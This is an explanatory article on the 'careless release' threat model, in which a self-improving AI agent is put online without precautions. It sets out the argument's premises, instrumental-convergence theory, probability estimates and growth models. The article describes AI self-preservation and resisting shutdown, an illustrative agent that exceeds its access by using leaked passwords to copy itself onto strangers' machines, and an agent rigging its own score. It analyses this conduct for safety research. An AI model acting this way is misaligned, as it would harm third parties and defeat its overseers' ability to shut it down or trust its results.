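# Careless release of self-improving AI on the open internet: the argument for early safety measures and the evidence for it

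## The scenario and the six premises behind it

Careless release of self-improving AI is a threat model (a specific account of how harm could come about) from AI safety. In this scenario, someone builds a self-improving AI system within the next decade or two and puts it on the internet without adequate precautions. The system then does serious harm before anyone can stop it. People who hold this view conclude that safety work has to start before such systems exist.

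For example, a small software company might set up an AI system to fix bugs in its customers' code. The engineers give it a server, a company payment card, open internet access and a score to raise. They also let it edit its own control program, because earlier versions did very little with that permission. Over a weekend the system tries thousands of edits and keeps the ones that raise the score. Some of these make it better at choosing the next edit. It rents more servers with the card and starts copies of itself on them. When the card reaches its limit, the copies log in to strangers' machines with passwords that customers had left in their code. On Monday the engineers switch off their server, but several hundred copies keep running elsewhere. Nobody at the company meant any harm, but shops and clinics find that their software has stopped working on machines that now carry the copies.

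### How an AI system could improve itself

The system in this scenario is an agent, an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions to complete a task. The model consists of weights, the trained numbers that determine its output for a given input. Whoever has the weights can run a copy, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. It sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the command the model returns, and sends back the result for the next round. The model and scaffold run on compute, the hardware and running time available to the system.

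Self-improvement means an AI system changes its own code, tools, training or computing resources to perform better. It becomes recursive when each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. An agent can also make one useful improvement to itself and then get stuck. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps accelerating until the system far exceeds human ability. People often confuse these three ideas, which causes much of the disagreement about the scenario.

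An AI agent can improve itself in three main ways. One is to rewrite its scaffold with better instructions, tools, or ways of checking work. This takes little compute, less than the other two, and the agent can test the result within minutes. But the weights don't change, so the model's own ability probably caps the gains.

Training a successor is a deeper change because it produces new weights, and it takes far more compute and data. AI companies, including Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already use their models for parts of this work. Stuff, a South African technology magazine, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's coding system generated 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from less than 5% in February 2025. People directly supervised the work, and Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". An agent could also start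 such training without permission. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers build tools to detect internal agents doing this.

The third route is to get more machines or run more copies. The copies together do more work per hour, and some of that work can go into the other two routes, though no single copy gets smarter.

Small gains from several sources might combine into a large one. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* divides the possible improvements into levels, from hardware through learning to the master algorithm, with around 30 sublevels. It argues that returns on each level shrink logarithmically, but that gains on different levels could multiply. Thirty improvements of 10% each would multiply to a factor of about 17, but only if the gains are independent. In practice, two optimisations often remove the same inefficiency, in which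 case the second adds nothing.

### The argument in six premises

The case for starting safety work early rests on these claims:

1. Timing: AI systems that can improve themselves arrive within ten to twenty years of the speaker's date.
2. Release: someone puts one online carelessly.
3. Survival: the system can obtain compute and keep running.
4. Growth: it goes on improving outside its maker's hands.
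5. Harm: its goals, or the side effects of pursuing them, do serious damage.
6. Lead time: safety measures take years to develop, and nobody can add them afterwards.

The premise about timing has a strong and a weak form. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) takes the weak form. Written for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it says that nobody could have much confidence in human-level AI arriving within the next few decades, but that the stakes made it best to "allow for the possibility of medium-term AI development". MIRI has since become much bolder. Its *The Problem*, published online in February 2025, says that its staff are uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised"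 if it were still two decades away. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sees a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. The weak form is enough to justify some early work, but not urgency or large sacrifices.

The chance of a careless release depends mostly on how many people hold a dangerous system. If each holder had a 1% chance per year of releasing it carelessly, independently of the others, the chance of at least one release in a given year would be about 5% with five holders and 87% with two hundred. Real holders aren't independent (they copy each other's precautions and live under the same laws), so these figures show only the direction of the effect. Open-weight models and cheap compute increase the number of holders.

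A release is careless if someone gives an AI system live internet access without meaning harm, but also without precautions matched to what the system can do. This definition is more useful than the one the writer Alexander Kruel used when he interviewed AI researchers about "badly done" AI. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives his definition as AI with general human-like ability that can modify itself and "is not provably non-dangerous". By that standard nearly everything is badly done, since nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a modern model.

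To survive, the system must rent, find or steal machines to run on, and outlast attempts to shut it down. A classic argument gives a reason to expect it to try, even without a survival instinct. For almost any goal, as MIRI puts it, a system that is still running is more likely to achieve the goal than one that isn't, so a capable goal-directed system will treat shutdown as an obstacle. Whether it succeeds in surviving depends on its skill. In most of the older literature, the machine is already far cleverer than its keepers when it outwits them, but in the careless-release scenario the system has to survive before most of its growth, with whatever abilities it had on the day of release.

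The growth premise covers the widest range of outcomes, from a released system that merely gets a bit better at spreading to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the pace of growth. Better AI does better AI research, which speeds growth up, but the easiest improvements come first, which slows it down. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because they saw AI as mainly a software problem and thought there might be a surplus of hardware by the time the software was ready. That assumption now looks weak for the largest models, whose training fills data centres. A system running on rented and stolen machines would probably find it much easier to rewrite its scaffold than to train a successor.

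The 2010 argument is that an AI system could harm people without malice. It could be indifferent to them and have other uses for the scarce resources they need. Muehlhauser and Helm give the standard short version, in which a self-improving AI becomes too powerful for anyone to stop and has goals that differ from ours. The software company's agent does more modest harm by occupying machines that other people were using.

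The lead-time premise combines two claims, and people tend to defend only one of them. The first, that safety measures take years, is fairly plausible for anything that involves new science. The second, that they can't come after the first failure, depends on how bad that failure is. MIRI holds that many problems with superintelligent systems don't show up at safe levels of ability, so developers must solve them "on the first critical try". Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that starting very early has a disadvantage, because it becomes easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI gets closer. Their answer was to begin with work whose benefits compound, such as founding research fields.

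### Why the conclusion needs all six

If any one of the six premises is false, the argument for starting now loses most of its force. If the timing premise is false, people can wait. If nobody releases such a system carelessly, the effort should go toward stopping criminals and preventing laboratory accidents. If the system can't survive, somebody will unplug it. If it can't grow, it can do only what it could do on its first day, which its makers might have tested. If it does no harm, it is only a curiosity. If safety measures don't need lead time, engineers can fix the problem when they see it.

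Timing, release, survival, growth and harm describe a chain of events, so the probability p of the whole chain is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the earlier links. If each is 0.8, p is about 0.33; if each is 0.5, p is about 0.03. Sceptics like this calculation because p shrinks fast as links are added, but they should be careful with it. A system capable enough to survive on the open internet is also more likely to be capable of improving itself, so the conditional probabilities can be a good deal higher than the separate ones.

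Lead time enters differently. Let L be the loss if the chain completes, and let E and A be the shares of that expected loss which safety work removes if it starts early and if it starts after the first such systems appear. Starting early is worth its extra cost C when

p × L × (E − A) > C.

The lead-time premise is that E is well above A. If the two are equal, the left side is zero, however large p and L are. If L is human extinction, a small p is enough for the argument.

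A weaker version of the scenario involves costly damage but no superintelligence. It needs much less growth, perhaps only enough for the system to keep ahead of the people deleting it. Some writers think that even very large catastrophes need little growth. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* cites scenarios by the researcher Kaj Sotala in which AI gains a decisive advantage without improving itself at all. The weaker version is easier to believe, but its supporters don't always notice that it conflicts with the lead-time premise. If the damage is recoverable, people can learn from it and build defences afterwards, which the premise denies. L gets smaller and A gets bigger. That leaves the ordinary case for precautions against expensive accidents, which is decent but much less dramatic.

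### Misuse and escape

Careless release looks similar from outside to two other dangers, deliberate misuse and escape during testing. In deliberate misuse, someone releases or directs a system in order to do harm. In an escape, the developers meant to contain the system, but the barrier failed. In a careless release, the person in charge means no harm and gives the system internet access without any serious barrier, thinking it's fine.

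These cases call for different measures. Warnings, defaults and good documentation might influence a careless engineer but won't stop a criminal. Stronger containment helps against escapes but not against people who never contain their systems. Some measures serve several purposes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends security good enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing a developer's critical software, which would prevent misuse by thieves, some escapes, and careless use of stolen copies. Some cases are borderline, such as a test that someone has connected to the live internet by mistake. Once a system is out, the questions about survival, growth and harm are the same however it got out, so an escape can be good evidence on those premises while showing little about how often people release systems carelessly.

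### Where the argument came from

The growth premise is the oldest part of the argument. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often omit that condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, as SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such predictions,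 points out. The failure of that prediction is a reason for caution about the timing premise, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about growth.

The lead-time argument followed within five years. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under his forum name, lukeprog (2012), quotes Good as arguing in 1970 that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. Good hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. The timeline also lists Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which may be the closest early match to the whole scenario. In the novel, a program learns to break into computers and spread, finds ways to improve its own intelligence, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. The novel shows that the idea is old but is not evidence about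 how likely it is.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, whose mission at the time, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, was to build safe advanced AI itself. His early design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, covered how to give such a system benevolent goals. Much of the debate over growth was with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange. These discussions supplied most of the reasoning about growth, harm and lead time, but much less about release and survival. The Institute's 2010 statement, for instance, starts from superintelligent systems that already have access to data networks.

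### Which evidence bears on which premise

Theoretical arguments are mainly relevant to the premises about growth, harm and lead time. They can show that an outcome is possible, or that a system with certain properties would tend towards it, but they rarely quantify it. For the growth premise, researchers can then use growth models to work out whether each round of improvement makes the next one larger or smaller. These models are also somewhat relevant to timing.

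Experiments on AI improving AI test growth more directly, but people usually supervise them and the developer pays for the compute, so they are weaker evidence about a system operating without human support. Tests of autonomous replication, in which an agent tries to set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help, are evidence about survival. Observed cases are the best evidence on release, because no laboratory can measure how careless people are. Old computer worms, which copy themselves between machines, also give some idea of how long unwanted software survives and what it costs to clean up. Forecasts and expert surveys are evidence about timing and hardly anything else.

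The premise about lead time is the hardest to test. The closest thing to direct evidence is the record of how long past safety measures took to develop and whether people managed to add them after the first failures.

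## Theoretical arguments for and against the scenario

### Why most goals favour growth and survival

The main theoretical support for the survival and growth premises is computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their makers had given them harmless goals. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

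Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, uses the example of a chess robot. The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. If the robot can change its own software, a better learning method will help it in every later game, so one good edit is worth far more than one good move. Extra hardware and energy also help, for chess and for nearly every other goal. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro also expected it to break into other machines and copy itself.

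Editing itself is risky for a self-improving system, because a bad edit could change its goal, and all its later actions would then serve a different one. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes, write out their goals explicitly and protect them from change. He allowed a few unusual exceptions. For instance, a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals, and let its rivals know, to deter attacks.

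He borrowed from economics the idea that such a system would come to maximise expected utility. In symbols, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the chance of each outcome given the action, and U(o) is a number for how well the outcome serves the system's goal. Anyone whose choices don't fit this pattern can lose resources for nothing. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect its own code would remove such flaws before any rival exploited them.

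Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that "very smart people" still disputed that a system with a goal would resist being shut down. But the one-sentence version ignores what the system could lose by resisting. If staying switched on is worth V to the system's goal, resisting works with probability q, and an attempt sets the goal back by c, the system gains by resisting only when q × V > c. A weak system whose owners would catch it therefore has a good reason to comply. So does a system that has finished its job, since V is then close to zero. However, a system may keep working even when its job is limited. Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the example of a powerful AI whose task is to clean the dust from exactly one room, and which uses up a large share of the world's resources rechecking its work.

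### What the argument assumes

The argument requires a system whose plans can include actions in the outside world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its programmers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to steal hardware. That is correct for an ordinary chess program, which can only make chess moves. It is much less reassuring about an agent like the software company's, which has a server, a payment card and internet access, and can therefore rent another machine.

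Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, disputed the assumption that future AI would run on strict logic, with explicit goal statements and a utility function. He described an alternative in which many small elements reach an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as he believed human minds do. He argued that such a system would take account of context, so one badly worded goal statement could not ruin its behavior. He added that no working human-level system of the logical kind existed, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of the other kind.

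Loosemore was largely right about the architecture. Today's language models are neural networks, and nobody has written a utility function into them. But Omohundro's argument is about what a system does, so it still applies if training produces a system that persistently gets tasks done. The seven billion people Loosemore uses as examples also tend to earn money, look after their health and avoid dying, though they rarely try to take over the world.

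Philosophers call Omohundro's pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this pattern does not establish how much power a system would pursue, so a prediction of catastrophic power-seeking needs a separate argument. Most people sometimes seek money and other forms of power, but very few want total control over humanity, and not only because they expect to fail.

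In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal model to assess the claim that power is useful for most goals. He finds some truth in it but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. A carelessly released system starts far from that point, so the theory is least useful for predicting its behavior just after release, when it still has to find a second server.

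Omohundro himself noticed one way growth could stall. If a robot's goal is to maximize a counter of games won, the easiest method is to write a bigger number into the counter. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of events in the world. But the software company gave its agent a score to raise. An agent that learns to rig its score doesn't need to get better at fixing bugs, although it still has a reason to protect the machine that holds the score.

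### How the number of actors affects the chance of a release

The theory behind the release premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each actor who holds a dangerous system has a chance p of releasing it carelessly in a given year. An actor avoids this with probability 1 − p, and n independent actors all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one careless release is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

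If each of 100 actors independently has a 1% chance of carelessly releasing a self-improving AI, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Ten companies that each run a 1% risk every year reach the same 63% in a decade, because each extra year adds risk in the same way as an extra actor.

Actors differ in how careful they are, and the careless ones add the most risk. If 99 actors each have a 0.1% chance of a release and one has a 50% chance, the chance of at least one release is about 55%. Without the careless actor, it is about 9%.

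The formula also ignores the correlation between actors who share laws and precautions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone adopts a safe default setting and nobody releases anything, and a 10% chance that everyone adopts an unsafe one, which gives each actor a 10% chance of a release. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%, and the expected number of releases among 100 actors is still one, but the chance of at least one release falls from 63% to about 10%. Correlation therefore makes a bad year less likely but much worse, with about ten systems loose at once. In the extreme case, where either everyone releases a system or nobody does, the chance of at least one release is p, the same as for a single actor.

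An early accident could also frighten the other actors into taking more care. That would prevent some later releases, but not the first.

In the 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio invited experts to put probabilities on four statements about what could happen if society and its regulations stayed much as they were.

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
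- B: if so, someone on Earth will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He combined the answers as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

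B is misuse, and C includes careless release. If all four probabilities are 0.5, a value used only for illustration, the result is about 0.19, or 0.125 if there is no misuse. The formula assumes that B and C are independent once A is true, which is doubtful because wide access makes both more likely.

Because C concerns "someone on Earth", a respondent might trust almost every engineer and still have to give it a high value. Bengio points to Auto-GPT, a program that turned ChatGPT into an agent, as proof that this step is easy. Somebody soon told a version called Chaos-GPT, as a joke, to destroy humanity. Bengio also notes that people knowingly take serious risks. Scientists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

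Bengio suggests that restricting access to the system by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost the same factor. This holds only if a release was already unlikely. If each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it, cutting the number of actors from 100,000 to 100 lowers the overall risk from about 9.5% to 0.01%. If each has a 1% chance, the same cut lowers the risk only from near certainty to 63%. Moderate limits on access therefore do little to reduce the risk once many careless people have the system.

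### Demski's attempts to put numbers on the scenario

In his blog post *Risk Estimate* (2009), the AI researcher Abram Demski tried to quantify the overall risk and named four estimates to chain together: how fast computing power will grow, how intelligent AI will be on given hardware, how likely it is to be unfriendly given the goals programmers might choose, and how well people could respond. These cover timing, growth, harm and part of survival, but not careless release.

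Demski wanted whole distributions for the second estimate, with the later estimates depending on the intelligence level reached. This is better than multiplying four averages. Suppose weak and strong AI are equally likely, and that weak AI has a 10% chance of being unfriendly and people have a 10% chance of failing to stop it. Suppose both figures are 90% for strong AI. The correct risk is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41, but multiplying the averages gives 0.25.

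Demski gave numbers in 2012, when Kruel interviewed him and asked for the chance of human extinction from "badly done" AI. Demski said that AI matching Kruel's definition arguably existed already and had done little harm, so he assumed Kruel meant roughly human-level AI. He then named five conditions under which extinction would be quite likely. The last column of the table shows what the product of the five probabilities would be if the condition in that row were certain.

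| Condition | Demski's value | Product if this value were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous, with long-term goals | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| It is not socialised (other people's reactions have not taught it to behave) | 0.1 | 0.0045 |
| It finds spare computing power online | 0.9 | 0.0005 |
| Its goal is very bad for humans | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| It has no peers of similar ability | 0.1 | 0.0045 |

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045, which Demski rounded up to 0.001 because extinction could also happen in other ways. His first version mistakenly included a sixth factor of 0.1, which gave 0.000045, and he rounded that to 0.0001 before a reader caught the mistake. Demski had not noticed an error of a factor of ten, which suggests that he had little feel for probabilities this small. Even 0.001 is hard to dismiss, since with eight billion people alive it corresponds to an expected loss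 of eight million lives.

Raising the values for autonomy, socialisation and peers can increase the product most, because they start low. Demski's 0.1 for autonomy looks out of date for this scenario because somebody has deliberately built an agent, although an agent given a weekend's task doesn't necessarily have long-term goals. Raising autonomy to 0.9, for example, increases the product to about 0.004. Raising socialisation and peers to 0.5 as well increases it to about 0.1, which is 225 times Demski's figure. Cutting the chance of a very bad goal from 0.5 to 0.05 would instead divide his figure by ten.

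On the condition about peers, Demski said that if the system did have peers, the question would become whether most of them had goals that were bad for humans. He expected that there would be many versions with different goals and experiences, and that most of them would cooperate with people. This is less reassuring if the peers are copies of one model, because they share weights and may well share the same bad goal.

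Uncertainty about the inputs raises the answer too. Bengio recommends averaging the whole product over the range of plausible values. Suppose each of Demski's three values of 0.1 stood for equal chances of 0.01 and 1, which average 0.505. If the three uncertainties are independent, the expected product is 0.505³ × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.058, more than a hundred times his answer. This would misrepresent his view, but it shows how much a single best guess can understate the expected product.

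Demski multiplied together factors that might reduce the risk, but he wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them. The remedy is to look equally hard for other routes to the same outcome and add their probabilities. Demski's rounding allowed 0.00055 for all other routes combined, which seems too little, since it is barely more than he allowed for the one narrow route he had described. He also admitted to the opposite bias in 2009, when he had started from the assumption that AI was terribly risky and adjusted from there.

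His estimate assumes that human-level AI is developed, and he estimated the timing separately. He gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2017, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2062, and said he had doubled and halved these figures within the previous few minutes.

He based his growth estimates on the view that intelligence is a combination of knowledge and processing power. He thought the system would keep gaining knowledge from the internet but run short of processing power, and that self-modification wouldn't fix the shortage. He therefore put the chance that a human-level system would become massively superhuman within five years at very near zero. If it copied itself or otherwise gained processing power, he raised the chance to 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. Survival and growth are then almost the same problem, because both depend on getting more machines. But he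 probably dismissed self-modification too quickly, since an edit that halves the computing a task needs helps as much as doubling the hardware.

### Whether a system would choose to improve itself

Salib, a law professor, applies the standard argument for AI risk to AIs that build other AIs. If a smarter AI with different goals is dangerous to the people who build it, it is also dangerous to a weaker AI that builds it. A system able to improve itself might therefore decline to do so until it knew how to make its successor share its goals. Omohundro's premises already imply this conflict, because they hold that a system has reason both to improve itself and to protect its goals from change.

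Copying the goal into the successor may not work. If the original's score counts only the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule would count only its own, and the two would compete. Training can also give an AI a different goal from the one its score describes. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting with more chests than keys, where opening each chest used up a key. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless.

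Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: recognizing the danger of a successor, improving AI, and solving alignment (making a system pursue the intended goals). If they recognize the danger first, they don't improve themselves. If they can improve themselves first, they do so until they recognize the danger. If they solve alignment before the danger would have stopped them, they can keep improving. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is by far the easiest of the three, because most people can follow the argument, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off around human ability, if the decision is up to the AI systems.

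He concedes that people may push on regardless, as Anthropic's staff already do with Claude's help.

Salib's argument is also weaker against a careless release than against a planned one, because the software company's agent keeps the edits that raise its score without considering what goals its successor will have. Salib sets aside improvement by luck or selection as less reliable than deliberate research, and he is probably right about training new models. But trial and error may be enough for scaffold edits, which an agent can test within minutes.

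Some improvements, such as better tools and more machines, also carry little risk of changing the system's goal because they don't change its weights. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would compete with each other, that large groups of agents often behave in ways no member intended, and that improving the hardware might require a chip factory, which people would notice. But renting a server doesn't require a factory. His objection is strongest against training a successor, which was already the hardest way for an escaped system to improve itself.

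Danger could also affect whether a system chooses to upgrade itself. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) allows that a system may accept a change to its goals when the alternative, such as shutdown, is worse for those goals. Suppose a hunted system has a 10% chance of surviving without an upgrade and a 60% chance with one. The upgrade serves its present goal whenever that goal has more than a one-in-six chance of remaining intact. In a laboratory where the system would survive with 95% probability anyway, the goal would need at least a 95% chance of remaining intact, even if the upgrade made survival certain. A hunted system therefore has much more reason to risk an upgrade than the cautious one Salib describes.

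### Dependence on human-run power and hardware

An escaped system runs on machines that people own, power and repair. Stolen machines can go offline at any moment, the connections between ordinary computers are slow, and people who own large clusters notice when someone else is using their machines. In an emergency, governments could disconnect data centres or cut undersea cables.

How much this helps depends on the hardware one copy needs. If a full copy runs on a laptop, it could hide on far too many machines to search. If it needs a dozen powerful machines with fast connections between them, most suitable hosts are in data centres with professional staff.

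In a simple model, each copy sets up an average of b new copies a day, and defenders delete a share d of the copies each day. The expected number of copies after t days is the starting number times e^((b − d)t). With b at 0.2 and d at 0.1, the number doubles about every seven days. If defenders raise d to 0.3, it halves in the same time. Chance also matters early on. At the first pair of rates, a single copy's line dies out with probability d/b, which is 50%, but the probability that the lines of ten copies all die out is only about 0.1%. Real rates would change as both sides learned, but a response before the copies spread would be much more effective than the same response a week later.

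Bengio lists reasons people might fail to unplug a dangerous system, drawing on an overview by Oliver Sourbut. Its power might grow too quickly or quietly, it might have spare copies or replicate itself, and people who relied on its services might resist. Cutting off the internet would also do enormous damage, so governments would hesitate unless they were sure of the threat.

An AI's dependence on people is a better argument that it would not cause human extinction than that it could not survive. A system that needs power stations has a reason to keep their workers alive, at least until machines can do the same jobs. Demski also thought that many goals would be easier to reach by cooperating with people, unless the system was vastly more intelligent than they were. Even a system that left power stations intact could still ruin a lot of software.

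### The complaint that intelligence is treated as magic

Some sceptics accept that a system could survive online but think proponents of the scenario treat intelligence as magic. A hundred modern scientists sent back to ancient Rome, even with machine guns, might not conquer it, because they would run out of ammunition and have no factories to make more. Similarly, a very clever AI system would have to discover new technologies, test them and get somebody to build them.

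Loosemore objects to the many stories in which an AI is clever enough to defeat everyone, yet too stupid to notice that its makers never wanted what it is doing. He argues that an intelligent system would know its own reasoning was fallible, and would reconsider when its engineers told it that something had gone wrong. Bengio replies that understanding what people want is different from acting on it. I think Bengio is right, but Loosemore's argument does count against stories that depend on a simple misunderstanding. It helps less after a careless release, because the engineers might not find out about the problem for days.

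The objection that the scenario treats intelligence as magic is strongest against sudden world domination, because physical work limits how much a project can gain from faster thinking. If a tenth of a project consists of experiments and construction that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times faster. If the share is half, the project can be at most twice as fast.

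But serious harm may not require new technology. Bengio points out that a virus could be catastrophic despite having no intelligence, and that an AI system could pay or manipulate people to do physical work. Criminals might do a well-paid job without knowing that the client was a machine. The software company's agent needs even less, because passwords, payment cards and rented servers already exist.

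## Growth models: whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which began on a blog in 2008, was about where progress in AI comes from. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull far ahead of everyone else, because a system that improves its own design can use each gain to find the next. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations scattered across the economy. Projects copy and trade such innovations, so it is hard for any one project to build a large lead. A stray system, one running outside its maker's control, would be a very small project in such an economy.

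Yudkowsky (2013) made the question more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by asking how much an AI system gains when it reinvests its cognitive work in better hardware and algorithms for itself. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on k.

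Yudkowsky described what different values of k might mean for AI. With k below one, the easy discoveries run out, and millions of AI copies of a great mathematician achieve little more than one copy. With k slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the world economy until it doubles every one to twelve months, but each system contributes only a tiny fraction of the progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the account was fair. With k well above one, the first system to reach that point improves very quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing servers, since neither requires a new chip factory. Yudkowsky argued for this last case but treated the size of the returns as an open problem.

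### The standard model

Economists usually start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the capability of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units,

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × R^λ.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much the pace of progress increases with research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work.

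Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. Better AI gets more research out of the same machines, so effort is A × C, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, A grows at a steady exponential rate. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Suppose, only as an illustration, that λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

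| | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.81 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

With β at 0.2, the doubling time shrinks so fast that A becomes infinite after about 5.3 years. No real machine can reach infinite A, so some limit that the equation leaves out must stop the growth first.

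### Why a stray system would fall behind

In this model, compute C changes the speed of growth but not whether growth accelerates, because the exponent λ − β doesn't depend on C. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. In the simplest version of that model, adding compute or researchers makes progress faster but not self-amplifying.

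Speed matters a great deal for a stray system, though. If it has a thousandth of a laboratory's compute and λ is 0.5, it starts about 32 times slower, since the square root of 1,000 is about 32. If the laboratory needs a year for its first doubling, the stray system needs 32. Even with β at 0.8, the laboratory finishes all ten doublings in the table before the stray system finishes one. The factor of 32 would fall to about 8 if λ were 0.3 and rise to 1,000 if λ were 1.

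The gap would also widen, because laboratories keep buying hardware. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010. If a laboratory's total compute grew at that rate, a stray system that began with a thousandth of the laboratory's compute and gained no hardware would have about a twenty-thousandth after two years.

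So a stray system that depends on its own research improves far more slowly than the laboratories do. It can avoid this only by getting more compute or by using the laboratories' advances.

In the earlier copying example, the number of copies doubles about every seven days. If each new copy ran on an additional machine, compute would grow a thousandfold in ten doublings, or about ten weeks. A system might also get better at finding machines as it improves. Suppose each doubling of capability lets it double its compute. Effort then grows with A², and growth accelerates when 2λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, each doubling of capability takes 0.87 times as long as the last, although the same system would slow down on fixed hardware. Defenders weaken this feedback loop when they delete copies.

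Extra machines may speed up research less than their number implies. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams with twice the resources of one could do the same work twice. A second copy of a blueprint is mostly worthless. Duplication could be worse for a stray system, because its copies share the same weights and are likely to have similar ideas. They would have to divide the work over ordinary internet connections while people were trying to shut them down.

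Borrowing improvements is probably easier than doing the research to make them. A stray system could read published papers, or download a newer open-weight model and run that in place of its own. It would then keep up with published AI without doing any research. But switching to new weights would again endanger its goal in the way Salib describes.

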